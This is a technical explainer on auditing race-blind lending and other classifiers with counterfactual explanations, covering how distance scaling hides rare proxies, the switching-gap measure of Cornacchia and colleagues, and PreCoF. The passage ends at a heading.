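An auditor of a race-blind classifier has to change an input the classifier uses, then interpret the result using race data from another source. The simplest input to change is a suspected proxy for race. Moving an applicant out of the marked neighbourhood raises the lender's score by 0.6, whatever the applicant's race, and race records show which group the neighbourhood input hurts more. This method tests only the proxies the auditor has thought of.

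The auditor can also let a search change any of the inputs until the classifier approves the applicant, then check whether the changed applicant resembles members of a different group. Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023) do this in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness* with a sensitive-feature classifier, a second model that predicts race or another protected attribute from the same inputs. They treat it as a warning sign if the changes that lead to approval repeatedly move applicants from one predicted group to another.

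Another option is to compare each person with a counterpart of another race. Black and colleagues note that flipping the attribute is "not an option" when a classifier doesn't use it directly, so they match each member of one group with a similar member of the other and compare the two decisions. The counterpart can differ in income, address and anything else that varies between the groups. Kusner and colleagues construct the counterpart with a causal model, changing race and then recalculating the variables that the causal model treats as effects of race.

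## Why are counterfactuals that change race penalised when a group is under-represented?

A search for the nearest counterfactual has to compare changes in different units, such as a rise in income and a move to another neighbourhood. To do this, it commonly divides each change by how much that input varies in the training data. An input that is the same for nearly everyone varies little, so changing it adds a lot to the distance. When one group is small, this applies to race and to many of its proxies.

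In the preprint of their law-school experiment, Wachter and colleagues scaled the inputs because an unscaled search mostly changed students' GPAs. It did so because GPAs cover a much narrower range of numbers than exam scores. Once they divided each input by its standard deviation, three of the four GPAs stayed the same. They also remarked that the effects of race were now "relatively small" and that race "naturally doesn't vary" in the counterfactuals.

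### The cost of changing a 0/1 input

Suppose the distance function divides each squared change by the variance of that input (the square of its standard deviation) and adds up the results:

$$d(x,x') = \sum_k \frac{(x_k - x'_k)^2}{\mathrm{Var}_k}$$

Let race be 1 for Black applicants and 0 for white ones, and let p be the Black group share. The average of this input is p. A fraction p of people are 1 − p away from the average, and the remaining 1 − p are p away from it, so the variance is

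$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

Changing race is a squared change of 1, so it adds 1/(p(1 − p)) to the distance, where p is the group's share. This penalty is 4 when the share is 50%, 11.1 at 10% and 101 at 1%. At 6%, the Black share in the law-school data, it is 17.7, as much as raising an applicant's income by 4.2 standard deviations.

A counterfactual that changes a Black applicant's race to white carries the same penalty as one that changes a white applicant's race to Black, even though the first moves the applicant into the majority. The penalty is also the same whether 10% or 90% of applicants are Black, so a lender with very few white applicants would have the same problem.

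### One applicant, two explanations

Suppose the lender's formula includes race:

score = 0.3 × income − 0.6 × B

As before, B is 1 for Black applicants and the lender approves scores of zero or more. A Black applicant whose income is 0.67 standard deviations below the average scores −0.8.

Raising income alone would require an increase of 0.8 / 0.3 = 2.67 standard deviations, a squared distance of 2.67² = 7.11. Changing race as well adds 0.6 to the score, so income has to make up only the remaining 0.2. That takes a rise of 0.67 standard deviations, which adds 0.44 to the squared distance. With the change of race included, the total is 4.44 when half the applicants are Black and 11.56 when 10% are. The nearest counterfactual is therefore a white applicant with an average income when half the applicants are Black, but a Black applicant with a much higher income when 10% are, and then the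 explanation doesn't mention race.

The switch happens when the penalty for changing race is 7.11 − 0.44 = 6.67, which corresponds to a group share of about 18%. The lender treats this applicant the same way whether the group is above or below that share.

A stronger bias wouldn't necessarily make race reappear in the nearest counterfactual. When the group's share is 10%, changing race alone adds 11.1 to the distance, whereas an applicant who is 0.8 short can make up the gap by changing only income, at a distance of 7.11. The nearest counterfactual for that applicant would therefore leave race unchanged, however large its weight in the formula.

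Counting explanations across many applicants doesn't solve this. Suppose Black applicants' incomes follow the same bell curve as everyone else's. If 50% of applicants are Black, the nearest counterfactual changes race for 51% of the Black applicants this lender rejects. If 10% are Black, that falls to about 4%, and if 1% are, to practically nobody. An auditor who compared three such lenders by how often race appeared in the explanations would rate them very differently, although all three use the same formula.

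### When the lender removes race

Suppose the classifier again uses the neighbourhood input, N, instead of race, with the same weight of −0.6. N is still 1 for 60% of Black applicants and 5% of white ones. An applicant in the marked neighbourhood with the same income as before is again 0.8 short.

If 10% of applicants are Black, N is 1 for 10.5% of applicants, and changing it adds 1/(0.105 × 0.895) = 10.64 to the distance. Adding the 0.44 for income gives about 11.09, so the search returns the income-only explanation, which has a distance of 7.11. If half the applicants are Black and the residential pattern stays the same, N is 1 for 32.5% of applicants. The neighbourhood explanation then has a distance of 5.00 and becomes the nearest. Under these assumptions, the explanation leaves out the neighbourhood when less than about 24% of applicants are Black.

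The penalty on a proxy depends on how rare the proxy is. Suppose 90% of Black applicants and 45% of white applicants rent their homes. Even if only 10% of applicants are Black, about half of all applicants rent, so the penalty for changing that input is 4, and a search could easily return a counterfactual that changes it. With a 1% Black share and the original residential pattern, the penalty for changing the neighbourhood is 19, far less than the 101 for changing race. A numerical proxy, such as the average income in an applicant's postcode, avoids this penalty because the search divides the change in it by its spread.

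These calculations hold the spread of incomes fixed, but a different racial mix could also change the standard deviation of income, and therefore the penalty for raising it. They also assume the lender uses only one other input, which makes race and its proxies easier to find than they would usually be. Suppose the lender adds length of credit history, also with a weight of 0.3 per standard deviation. The search can then spread the improvement over two inputs, and the penalty without changing neighbourhood (or race) falls from 7.11 to 3.56. Changing race as well carries a penalty of at least 4.22, so race disappears from this applicant's explanation even when half the applicants are Black.

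### What the software does

Many programs scale inputs by the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance between people's values for an input and that input's median. According to *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (2026), this is still a common way to scale numerical inputs.

Dividing by the median absolute deviation (MAD) fails when race is coded as 0 or 1. If a group's share is below 50%, more than half of the people have the median value of 0, so the MAD is also 0 and the distance function divides by zero. Russell pointed this out, as did *Principled Diverse Counterfactuals in Multilinear Models* (2022). The distance assigned to a change of race is then undefined unless whoever wrote the software chose another scale.

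Wachter and colleagues used the MAD for the final law-school results in their journal article. Race changed for both Black students in those results, so their program must have had a workable scale for race, but the article doesn't give it. The article also describes a distance that divides squared changes by the standard deviation. With this distance, the penalty for changing race is 2, 3.3 and 10 for group shares of 50%, 10% and 1%. The penalty also depends on the units. If the standard deviation of income is £10,000, the penalty for the income rise in the lender example is 7.11 when income is measured in standard deviations and 71 when it is measured in thousands of pounds.

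For each 0/1 input, Russell replaced the median absolute deviation (MAD) with the standard deviation times a constant, to make it comparable with the MADs of the other inputs. The correct constant is 0.67, but the paper gives its reciprocal, 1.48. When a group makes up 6% of the data, changing race is penalised as much as changing another input by 6.2 MADs if the constant is 0.67, and by 2.8 MADs if it is 1.48.

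Other tools apply a fixed penalty for changing a category, so a group's share of the data has no effect on the penalty for changing race. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019) divides numerical changes by the MAD and counts any change of category as 1. *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2020) also counts a change of category as 1, but divides a numerical change by the whole range of that input. *GeCo* (2021) uses the same distance function as the 2020 paper.

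A fixed penalty for changing race can still keep race out of the explanation. The table shows the results of five distance functions for the Black applicant who is 0.8 short, using the formula with race and income. The results rest on the assumption that incomes follow a bell curve and span eight standard deviations from lowest to highest.

| Distance function | Income alone | Race and income, 50% share | Race and income, 10% share | Race and income, 1% share | When does the nearest counterfactual change race? |
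|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared change ÷ variance | 7.11 | 4.44 | 11.56 | 101.5 | Share between 18% and 82% |
| Squared change ÷ standard deviation | 7.11 | 2.44 | 3.78 | 10.5 | Share between 2.3% and 97.7% |
| Change ÷ standard deviation | 2.67 | 2.67 | 4.00 | 10.7 | Never (a tie at 50%) |
| Change ÷ MAD, with race fixed at 1 | 3.95 | 1.99 | 1.99 | 1.99 | Always |
| Change ÷ range, with race fixed at 1 | 0.33 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 | Never |

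In the last row, changing race adds as much distance as moving from the lowest income in the data to the highest. A lender's bias would have to be enormous for changing race to be the smallest change that gets an applicant approved.

Karimi and colleagues showed a similar effect for age in a 2020 experiment. They trained a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) on the Adult census data and explained its decisions for 500 people it had classified negatively. The nearest counterfactual changed age for 13.2% of them when distance was the number of inputs changed, 20.4% when it was the sum of the sizes of the changes, and 84.4% when it was the size of the largest change. The classifier was the same each time, so an auditor who reported only one of these figures would be describing the distance function as much as the classifier.

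### Other reasons race can drop out

Some searches also require the counterfactual to be plausible, meaning that it resembles people in the training data. In *FACE*, Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2020) link people in a network if their records are close together, and count links through regions with little data as longer. The program then finds the shortest route from the applicant to someone with the desired decision, and can reject destinations where the density of similar people is below a threshold. They favour denser regions partly because classifiers tend to be less reliable where there is little data.

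The penalty for changing a 0/1 input is the same in both directions, but the effect of a density threshold depends on the direction of the change. If 10% of applicants are Black and both groups have the same bell curve of incomes, white applicants with average incomes are more than 60 times as common as Black applicants with incomes two standard deviations above average. For the applicant who is 0.8 short, a density threshold could rule out the Black counterfactual with a high income and leave the white one with an average income, so race would reappear in the explanation. For a white applicant who was approved, the same threshold could rule out the counterfactual "you would have been rejected if you were Black", because Black records are scarce at every income.

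The network can also separate the groups entirely. FACE links two people only if the distance between them is below a chosen limit. If 10% of applicants are Black and inputs are scaled to a standard deviation of 1, any two people of different races are at least 3.3 apart. A limit below 3.3 would leave no links between Black and white applicants, so no counterfactual could change race in either direction. Poyiadzi and colleagues demonstrated FACE on an artificial dataset and images of handwritten digits, so their results don't show how often this would happen with loan applicants.

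Many programs also let the user freeze inputs that people can't change. Karimi and colleagues do this by requiring an input to keep its original value, and Poyiadzi and colleagues suggest removing every link between people of different sexes. This makes sense for advice, since nobody can change race or become ten years younger. In an audit, however, freezing removes the changes the auditor is looking for. A race-blind lender has no race input to freeze, but it may freeze proxies such as age or marital status. Karimi and colleagues froze age, sex and marital status when they produced advice for a borrower.

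When race has several values, a common method gives each category its own 0/1 input, so changing category alters two inputs and adds a penalty for each. Even with two groups of equal size, coding race this way raises its penalty from 4 to 8, enough to remove it from the explanation for the applicant who is 0.8 short. Russell avoids the double penalty by counting only the new category. The penalty for moving into a category with a 1% share is then about 4.6 times the penalty for moving into one with a 30% share.

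Some developers merge small categories into "other" before they train a classifier, so the original group cannot appear in any counterfactual. Rules learned from the data can also rule out combinations that happen to be missing from it, such as single women borrowing for a car in Sonna and Grastien's example. Smaller groups are likely to have more of these gaps.

### When the classifier really does rely less on race

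A group's small share of the data can change the classifier itself, not just the explanations. Many developers use regularisation, which penalises large weights during training so that the classifier doesn't fit accidental patterns in the data. *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression* (Larsson and Wallin, 2025) showed that regularisation can shrink the weights of rare 0/1 inputs more than those of common ones.

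They studied two standard methods, ridge regression, which penalises squared weights, and the lasso, which penalises their absolute size and can reduce a weight to exactly zero. In a simplified case with no noise and no correlation between inputs, ridge regression multiplies the true weight of an unscaled 0/1 input by

$$\frac{q(1-q)}{q(1-q)+\lambda/n}$$

Here q is the fraction of people for whom the input is 1, n is the number of people, and λ is the regularisation strength. If λ/n is 0.1, ridge regression keeps 71% of the true weight when q is 50%, 47% when q is 10%, and 9% when q is 1%. Dividing each input by its standard deviation before training raises this to 91% for every value of q.

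The same scaling doesn't solve the problem for the lasso. When the true weight is 0.6 and λ/n is again 0.1, the lasso estimates it as 0.40 if q is 50%, 0.27 if q is 10% and zero if q is 1%. Larsson and Wallin show that dividing by the variance removes this dependence on q, but makes the estimated weights more variable.

If the lasso reduces the weight of N from 0.6 to 0.27, living in the marked neighbourhood lowers an applicant's score by less. If it reduces the weight to zero, the neighbourhood no longer affects the score, although other inputs that correlate with race may take over part of its effect. To distinguish a reduced weight from a penalty in the distance function, the auditor can change N in an applicant's record and rerun the classifier. If the score still moves by 0.6, the classifier relies on N as much as before, even though the explanation omits it.

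If researchers test the penalty by removing Black applicants from the training data and training a new classifier, both the classifier and the scaling of the distance function may change. To isolate the effect of the distance function, they would need to keep the same classifier and vary only the group share used to calculate the distances.

### Does imbalance matter in practice?

Zagorac (2024), in *A Study on Counterfactual Explanations*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, found that imbalance between outcomes in the data had little overall effect on the quality of explanations. This does not contradict the arithmetic above, because Zagorac removed people with one outcome from three datasets until the split was 90 to 10, without controlling the share of any racial group.

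Zagorac then measured whether the counterfactuals got the desired decision, how far they were from the original records, and how closely they resembled people who really had the desired outcome. The thesis doesn't report which inputs changed. Zagorac calculated the fraction of inputs that stayed the same, but left it out of the results because it was so close to zero. Nearly every input changed in nearly every counterfactual, so counting which inputs changed would have revealed little about race.

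The overall finding also had a large exception. For one version of the search that Wachter and colleagues proposed, the fraction of counterfactuals that got the desired decision fell from 99% to 27% on the German credit data. The drop was much smaller on the two larger datasets. Zagorac also found that counterfactuals were further away for a subgroup that the classifier was biased against.

The evidence for the penalty is mostly mathematical. If a distance function divides by the variance or standard deviation, a smaller group share must increase the distance added by a change of race. *Latent-CF* (2020) similarly says that scaling by the MAD "discourages changing features with low variance". Russell used the penalty to explain the results for five law students, and Karimi and colleagues showed that the choice of distance can greatly affect how often a protected attribute appears in counterfactuals.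 But none of these studies varied a racial group's share while keeping the classifier fixed, so it is unclear how often the penalty hides race or a proxy in real audits.

### Correcting for the penalty

The most direct remedy is for the auditor to force the change by setting a suspected proxy to its other value, keeping it there, and searching over the remaining inputs. Wachter and colleagues did this for race but kept only the nearer of the two results. An auditor should report both.

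For the applicant in the marked neighbourhood, the two results would be:

- With the neighbourhood unchanged, the applicant needs an income 2.67 standard deviations higher.
- Outside the neighbourhood, the applicant needs an income 0.67 standard deviations higher.

The difference of two standard deviations measures how much living in that neighbourhood disadvantages the applicant. It excludes the penalty for changing the neighbourhood input, so it is the same whether 1% or 50% of the applicants are Black.

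Comparing a search that freezes race with one that merely allows it to change can miss unfairness when a group is under-represented. As Zagorac describes it, *CERTIFAI* (2019) uses this comparison to test fairness for individuals, and treats a difference in distance as grounds for a complaint. With a 50% Black share and race as an input, the applicant who is 0.8 short could complain, because the distance would be 7.11 with race frozen and 4.44 with race free. With a 10% share, both searches would return the same income-only counterfactual at 7.11, so the test would find no difference.

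Karimi and colleagues made a similar comparison for people whose nearest counterfactual changed their age. Holding age fixed increased the average distance by 9%, 100% or 33%, depending on which of the three distance functions they used. This is good evidence that age mattered for those people, but the comparison excludes anyone whose explanation omitted age because of the distance function.

Asking for several different explanations can help, as it did for some of Russell's law students, but it may miss the proxy. Russell's program bans a change once it has used it, but lifts the ban if no counterfactual would otherwise be left. For the applicant in the marked neighbourhood, it would first suggest a higher income and then ban changes to income. Moving house alone would leave the applicant 0.2 short, so the program would allow income to change again, find the same explanation and stop without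 mentioning the neighbourhood.

The auditor can also vary the weights in the distance function and record when the proxy drops out of the nearest counterfactual. For this applicant, the neighbourhood stays in as long as changing it adds less than 6.67 to the distance. That threshold depends on the applicant and the lender's formula but not on the group share, so it is more informative than a single explanation. The R package *counterfactuals* (2023), for example, makes this easy by letting users replace the default distance function in three of its search methods. Alternatively, the auditor could calculate the spread of each input from a sample with equal numbers of Black and white applicants. Changing the neighbourhood would then add only 4.56 to the distance.

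If a weight is too low, the search may change an input unnecessarily, so the auditor should check each change by restoring the original value, as with race.

Forcing each rare 0/1 input in turn is feasible, since 50 such inputs would require 50 extra searches per applicant, but testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Russell estimated that fixing all the valid combinations by brute force would take about 4 million runs on one credit dataset. Forcing also requires a particular input to force. A proxy made of 25 numerical inputs, each only weakly related to race, largely avoids the penalty for rare categories, but changing any one of those inputs would not look like a change of race.

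## Does a rejected applicant have to resemble another racial group to be approved?

When a proxy for race consists of many inputs, changing them can look like a change of race only if several change together. Cornacchia and colleagues based their 2023 audit method on this idea.

### Counting the switches

In their example, a bank's classifier refuses a loan to Anna, a researcher with a good income who got a permanent contract two months ago. The classifier does not use gender as an input. A search program, the generator, changes details such as the length of her contract and her monthly income until the classifier approves the loan. A sensitive-feature classifier, trained to predict gender from the same inputs, then labels the original record female and the approved version male.

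In the experiments, the generator makes 100 approved versions of each rejected person. The person's score, called CFlips (short for "counterfactual flips"), is the share of those versions that switch group:

$$\text{CFlips}(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbb{1}\left[s(x'_i)\neq s(x)\right]$$

Here x is the original record, x′ᵢ is one of its k approved versions, and s is the sensitive-feature classifier's prediction. The term in the sum is 1 if the predicted group changes and 0 if it doesn't. The auditor averages the scores of the rejected people in each group, and the difference between the two averages is ΔCFlips, which we call the switching gap. *Counterfactual Fair Opportunity* (Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper on the same experiments, specifies that the auditor counts only people whose group the sensitive-feature classifier predicts correctly.

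For the lender that penalises one category of neighbourhood, 57% of applicants from those neighbourhoods are Black, compared with 4.5% elsewhere. The sensitive-feature classifier's best guess is therefore that applicants from those neighbourhoods are Black and all others are white. The applicant who is 0.8 short of approval could get the loan with an income 2.67 standard deviations higher, and the classifier would still predict Black. If the same applicant lived elsewhere, an income 0.67 standard deviations higher would be enough, but the prediction would change to white. If the generator produced only these two counterfactuals, CFlips would be 50%.

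If the audit used only the nearest counterfactual, CFlips would be 0% when 10% of applicants are Black, because the distance measure penalises changing a rare input. Generating 100 varied counterfactuals makes it more likely that some change the neighbourhood.

### Ten models and two generators

Cornacchia and colleagues used the Adult census data (45,222 people, used to predict who earned more than $50,000), the German credit data (1,000 people), and the Communities and Crime data (1,994 rows). They studied race only in Communities and Crime, and their main results for the other two datasets concern gender. They tested on a tenth of each dataset, so the results on race come from 200 rows.

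They also made a reduced version of Adult by removing gender, race, age and marital status, along with every input whose correlation with any of those was above 0.35. Only six inputs remained, including education, occupation and weekly hours. The sensitive-feature classifiers still predicted gender with an AUC of about 0.8. Their accuracy was about 75%, compared with 68% for always guessing "male".

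Seven of the ten models were ordinary ones, such as logistic regression and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The other three used the protected attribute during training to make their decisions fairer, but didn't need it afterwards.

Both generators came from DiCE, an open-source program developed by Microsoft. One builds artificial records by a genetic search, which repeatedly combines and alters candidates. The other, KDtree, picks real records from the dataset. Cornacchia and colleagues also tried the program Karimi and colleagues published in 2020, but it never produced enough counterfactuals, and it found none for logistic regression on the Crime data.

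The table shows some of the results. The last three columns are in percentage points.

| Data | Model | Accuracy | Equal opportunity difference | Switching gap, artificial records | Switching gap, real records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime (race) | XGBoost | 85% | 29.4 | 78.9 | 76.8 |
| Crime (race) | Adversarial Debiasing | 81% | 18.8 | 74.1 | 74.1 |
| Crime (race) | Fair Classification | 75% | 13.7 | 27.1 | 18.4 |
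| Adult (gender) | XGBoost | 87% | 6.4 | 70.4 | 78.4 |
| Adult (gender) | Linear Fair Empirical Risk Minimization | 84% | 1.9 | 32.4 | 68.3 |
| Adult (gender) | Adversarial Debiasing | 85% | 14.0 | 8.0 | 53.9 |
| Adult (gender) | Fair Classification | 84% | 24.5 | 38.7 | 36.3 |
| Reduced Adult (gender) | Neural network | 82% | 1.7 | 92.4 | 89.4 |

On the Crime data, with XGBoost and artificial records, about 84% of the altered versions of non-white rows switched to white, while 5% of the altered versions of white rows switched to non-white. Only Fair Classification narrowed the gap much, and its accuracy was ten percentage points lower than XGBoost's.

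### A row of the Crime data is not a person

Cornacchia and colleagues say that each row of the Crime data is a state and that its race is the one that committed the most crimes there. Neither description matches the data. Each row is an American community, as in the crime model that Yeom and colleagues tested, and the variables listed on the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Communities and Crime* (2009) page do not include a count of crimes by race. The models predict whether a community's rate of violent crime is below the median, so a "rejected" row is a community with a high predicted crime rate.

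According to the companion paper, the setup reproduces that of *Fair Normalizing Flows* (Balunovic, Ruoss and Vechev, 2021), which labels a community non-white if the percentage of Black, Asian and Hispanic residents is more than a fifth of the percentage of white residents. In both studies, about 42% of communities are in that group.

Taken literally, the rule would label a community non-white if 80% of its residents were white and 20% were Black, since 80 / 5 = 16, which is less than 20. In practice, it's hard to tell which communities the rule labels non-white, because each column in the repository's data was rescaled separately to run from 0 to 1. According to the repository, comparing values between columns isn't meaningful.

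Other researchers use a different cut-off. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) describes a common choice of 0.06 on the column for Black residents, which labels 52% of the communities Black.

The derived label also affects how to interpret the accuracy of the sensitive-feature classifiers. They predicted race on the Crime data with an AUC of about 0.99, which Cornacchia and colleagues treat as evidence of proxies. But if the columns for racial composition were still among the 98 inputs, the classifiers could largely have recalculated the label from them. Cornacchia and colleagues don't say whether they removed those columns. *Fair Normalizing Flows* kept the percentage of white residents as an input, while the later *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (2026) removed the racial percentages and the columns broken down by race,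 along with several on age and immigration, leaving 72 inputs.

The main result on race is about communities, not loan applicants. The altered figures for a high-crime, non-white community usually resemble those of a whiter community.

### How large would the gap be if the generator chose at random?

Suppose a generator ignored the rejected record and simply returned random records with the good outcome. We can work out the resulting gap from the published rates. In the Crime data, 58% of communities are white and half of all communities have the good outcome. The rate is 55.4 points higher among white communities, which implies 73% for them and 18% for the others. White communities therefore make up

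0.58 × 0.73 / 0.50 = 85%

of those with the good outcome. If the sensitive-feature classifier were always right, a non-white community would switch group 85% of the time and a white one 15% of the time, a gap of 70 points. On Adult, the corresponding figure is 71 points, because about 85% of the high earners are men.

XGBoost's switching gaps on these two datasets, between 70 and 79 points, are not much larger. Most of each gap could arise because people or communities with good outcomes mostly belong to one group. That imbalance may well reflect an injustice, but comparing approval rates would reveal it more directly. XGBoost's rate of good outcomes was 66 percentage points higher for white communities than for the others, and Fair Classification's was 23 points higher.

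A difference in group size alone can also produce a gap. If 10% of a lender's applicants are Black, the rest are white, and the lender approves people by lottery, its decisions don't depend on race, directly or through proxies. But 90% of the approved records would belong to white applicants, so choosing counterfactuals at random from those records would give a switching gap of 80 points.

A generator that looks for similar records should do better than this, but it has to find 100 of them, and a small group may not have that many nearby. This scarcity can distort the results in either direction, by keeping race out of the nearest counterfactual or by exaggerating the switching gap when the generator draws on real records.

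### The same model can get very different scores

On the Adult dataset, the results for Adversarial Debiasing depended on whether the generator used artificial or real records. With artificial records, 43% of the approved versions of women switched group, compared with 35% for men, a gap of 8.0 points. With real records, the figures were 72% and 18%, a gap of 53.9 points. The gap was probably larger because most of the real high earners available to the generator were men, regardless of what the model had learned. An auditor who used only one generator could have called this model nearly fair or badly biased, depending on which one.

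The number of counterfactuals also matters, at least for some models. Cornacchia and colleagues found that most scores on Adult stabilized after about 20 counterfactuals per person. But for Linear Fair Empirical Risk Minimization, the gap with artificial records was 0.3 points at 10 counterfactuals, 18.8 at 50 and 32.5 at 100. They suggest that larger sets include counterfactuals further from the original person, and that these switch group more often.

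CFlips ignores distance, an acknowledged limitation, so a companion paper proposes a second measure. It ranks the versions from nearest to furthest and gives the one at rank r a weight of 1/log₂(r + 1). A person's score is the total weight of the versions that keep the same group, divided by the total weight of all versions.

With three versions, the weights are 1, 0.63 and 0.5. The score is 0.53 if only the nearest version switches group and 0.77 if only the furthest does, while CFlips would be 33% in both cases. But the weighting didn't make the results stable. For Linear Fair Empirical Risk Minimization, the gap on this second measure grew from 0.0007 with 10 versions to 0.26 with 100.

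The published gaps also leave out their direction. With Fair Classification on Adult, 57% of the approved versions of men switched group, compared with 27% for women. The companion paper reports this as a gap of 29.3 points, just as it would if women had switched more often. (The main paper gives 38.7 for the same model and generator.)

The choice of sensitive-feature classifier can matter even more. Cornacchia and colleagues tried three kinds, which gave similar results on the full Adult data and mostly similar ones on Crime. But on the reduced Adult data, the gap for logistic regression with real records was 84.2 points when a random forest predicted gender, 72.7 with a neural network, and 8.4 with XGBoost. The three had almost the same AUC, between 0.79 and 0.80, so checking that a sensitive-feature classifier performs reasonably well isn't enough to make the measured gap reliable.

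A gap of zero can mean there was nobody to compare. On the German data, the neural network that predicted gender labelled everyone male. It was right 69% of the time because 69% of the people were men, but it correctly identified no women. The results list a gap of 0.00 for all ten models in that test. An auditor should report how many people from each group are in the calculation, and treat the result as missing if a group is empty.

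### When the gap disagrees with approval rates

The equal opportunity difference and the switching gap can rank models in opposite orders. On the reduced Adult data, the neural network had the smallest equal opportunity difference of the ten models (1.7 points) but the largest switching gap with either generator. On the full Adult data, Adversarial Debiasing had the smallest switching gap with artificial records but the second-largest equal opportunity difference.

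The two results are compatible because the measures cover different people. The equal opportunity difference covers only people who have the good outcome, while the switching gap covers everyone the model rejects, whether or not the rejection was correct. A lender could approve creditworthy Black and white applicants at the same rate, even if the Black applicants it rejects would need to look much more like the white applicants it approves to get a loan.

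Sampling error could also explain some disagreements. In the Crime test data, only about 15 communities were both non-white and below the median for violent crime, so changing the predictions for two or three communities would be enough to produce the difference of almost 16 points between XGBoost and Fair Classification on equal opportunity.

Cornacchia and colleagues present their measure as a complement to existing ones. In *Fostering Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a doctoral thesis that develops the method further, Cornacchia writes that it is still an open question which fairness measure a deployed model should satisfy.

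### Ranking the proxies

Cornacchia and colleagues use the same counterfactuals to look for the inputs responsible. For each input, they calculate the correlation, across all the approved versions, between the change in that input and the change in the predicted probability of belonging to the privileged group. When a categorical input changes, the old category counts as −1 and the new one as +1.

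Inputs with correlations far from zero in either direction are suspected proxies. On the reduced Adult data, longer weekly hours went with a higher predicted probability of being male, and a move into clerical work went with a lower one. Neither input is an obvious proxy for gender, and both remained after all inputs with a correlation above 0.35 were removed, so the ranking can find proxies that a simple filter misses.

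It can also accuse the wrong input. Suppose two applicants in the marked neighbourhood are 0.8 and 1.0 short of approval, and the generator gives each of them one version that stays and one that moves:

| Applicant | Change in income (standard deviations) | Change in N | Change in predicted probability of being white |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 short, stays | +2.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 short, moves | +0.67 | −1 | +0.53 |
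| 1.0 short, stays | +3.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 short, moves | +1.33 | −1 | +0.53 |

The correlation is −1 for the neighbourhood, as it should be, but −0.95 for income, which is unrelated to race in this example. Income appears to be a proxy for race only because applicants who move to another neighbourhood need a smaller rise in income to be approved.

Real records cause another problem because the generator copies every input, including those that have no effect on the decision. Such an input could rank highly if it predicts race. In Tschantz's terms, it would have capacity without use. To check, the auditor can change only the suspected input and rerun both models. A proxy should affect both the lender's score and the prediction of race, although some proxies work only in combination with other inputs and would fail this check.

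### A lender that uses only income

Suppose a lender approves everyone who earns at least £45,000 and considers nothing else. Most white applicants earn more than £40,000 and most Black applicants earn less, so the sensitive-feature classifier predicts that anyone who earns £40,000 or more is white.

A Black applicant earning £30,000 would need to earn £45,000 to be approved, and the sensitive-feature classifier labels every approved version of that applicant white. It already labels a rejected white applicant earning £42,000 white, and that label doesn't change when the applicant's income is raised enough for approval. CFlips is 100% for the Black applicants included in the measure and 0% for the white ones, so the switching gap is 100 points, the largest possible.

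The lender might use income because it predicts repayment equally well in both groups and nothing else available does. Or it might have chosen income to exclude Black applicants, even though income predicts repayment poorly. The gap is 100 points either way, because the calculation uses no information about repayment or the lender's reasons.

Cornacchia and colleagues write that Anna's switch from female to male "demonstrates decision bias", but in their abstract they say only that a switch could be a warning sign of discrimination. The income example supports the more cautious wording. A large gap can show that approval is associated with characteristics more common in another group. To decide whether that is unfair, someone has to examine those characteristics and the lender's grounds for using them.

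Even with the same lender's rule and incomes as in the example, the auditor would have no gap to report if the sensitive-feature classifier drew its line at £50,000. The classifier would then label every rejected applicant Black, so no rejected white applicant would count.

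## Do the changes needed for approval differ between racial groups?

An auditor who has race records can also compare the changes themselves. Rejected Black and white applicants may have to change different inputs, or change the same inputs by different amounts.

### Which inputs have to change?

Goethals, Martens and Calders (2023), in *PreCoF*, look for inputs that decide one group's rejections more often than another's. They take each rejected person, change one input at a time, and see whether the classifier then approves. CoF(j, G) is the share of rejected people in group G for whom changing input j alone is enough. PreCoF, short for "predictive counterfactual fairness", is the difference between the groups:

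$$\text{PreCoF}(j)=\text{CoF}(j,\text{protected group})-\text{CoF}(j,\text{other group})$$

They illustrate this with ten invented pupils. A classifier that doesn't receive gender predicts that pupils will fail if they go to School 2 or have a low IQ. It predicts that four girls will fail, all with high IQs and at School 2. It also predicts that three boys will fail: one at School 1 with a low IQ, one at School 2 with a high IQ, and one at School 2 with a low IQ.

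| Input changed | Share of failed girls who would pass | Share of failed boys who would pass | PreCoF |
|---|---|---|---|
| School | 4/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| IQ | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| Hobby | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third boy is not counted under either school or IQ, because he would have to change both. Hobby is the feature most closely correlated with gender in these records, since the boys play basketball or football and the girls dance or play music. In Tschantz's terms, hobby has the capacity to act as a proxy for gender, but the classifier does not use it, so changing a hobby never alters a prediction.

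Suppose incomes follow the same bell curve in both racial groups, and the lender penalises one category of neighbourhood. Moving out of that category would be enough to get approval for 36.4% of the Black applicants it rejects and 4.6% of the white ones, so the neighbourhood input has a PreCoF of about 32 percentage points. This figure is the same whether 1% or 50% of applicants are Black. Unlike a search for the nearest counterfactual, which can penalise changes to rare inputs, the method has no distance function and so doesn't penalise them. Goethals and colleagues also wanted to avoid settings that a developer could adjust to hide bias.

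The method tries only a limited set of changes. For a numerical input, it tries the deciles, the values that divide the data into ten equal parts. For a categorical input, it tries at most ten of the most common categories, and normally only those that make up at least 1% of the training data. If a lender favoured one small, mostly white postcode with 0.5% of the applicants, the method would not normally try changing any applicant's postcode to that one.

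Income has a similar problem. The highest income the method tries, the top decile, is 1.28 standard deviations above the average, but an applicant in the marked neighbourhood needs 2. The applicant who is 0.8 short, and would still be 0.2 short after moving, is therefore not counted for either income or neighbourhood. The same is true of 38% of the Black applicants this lender rejects. A proxy made of 25 weakly related inputs would be even harder to find. Goethals and colleagues suggest extending the method to changes of two or more inputs.

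### Three tests on real data

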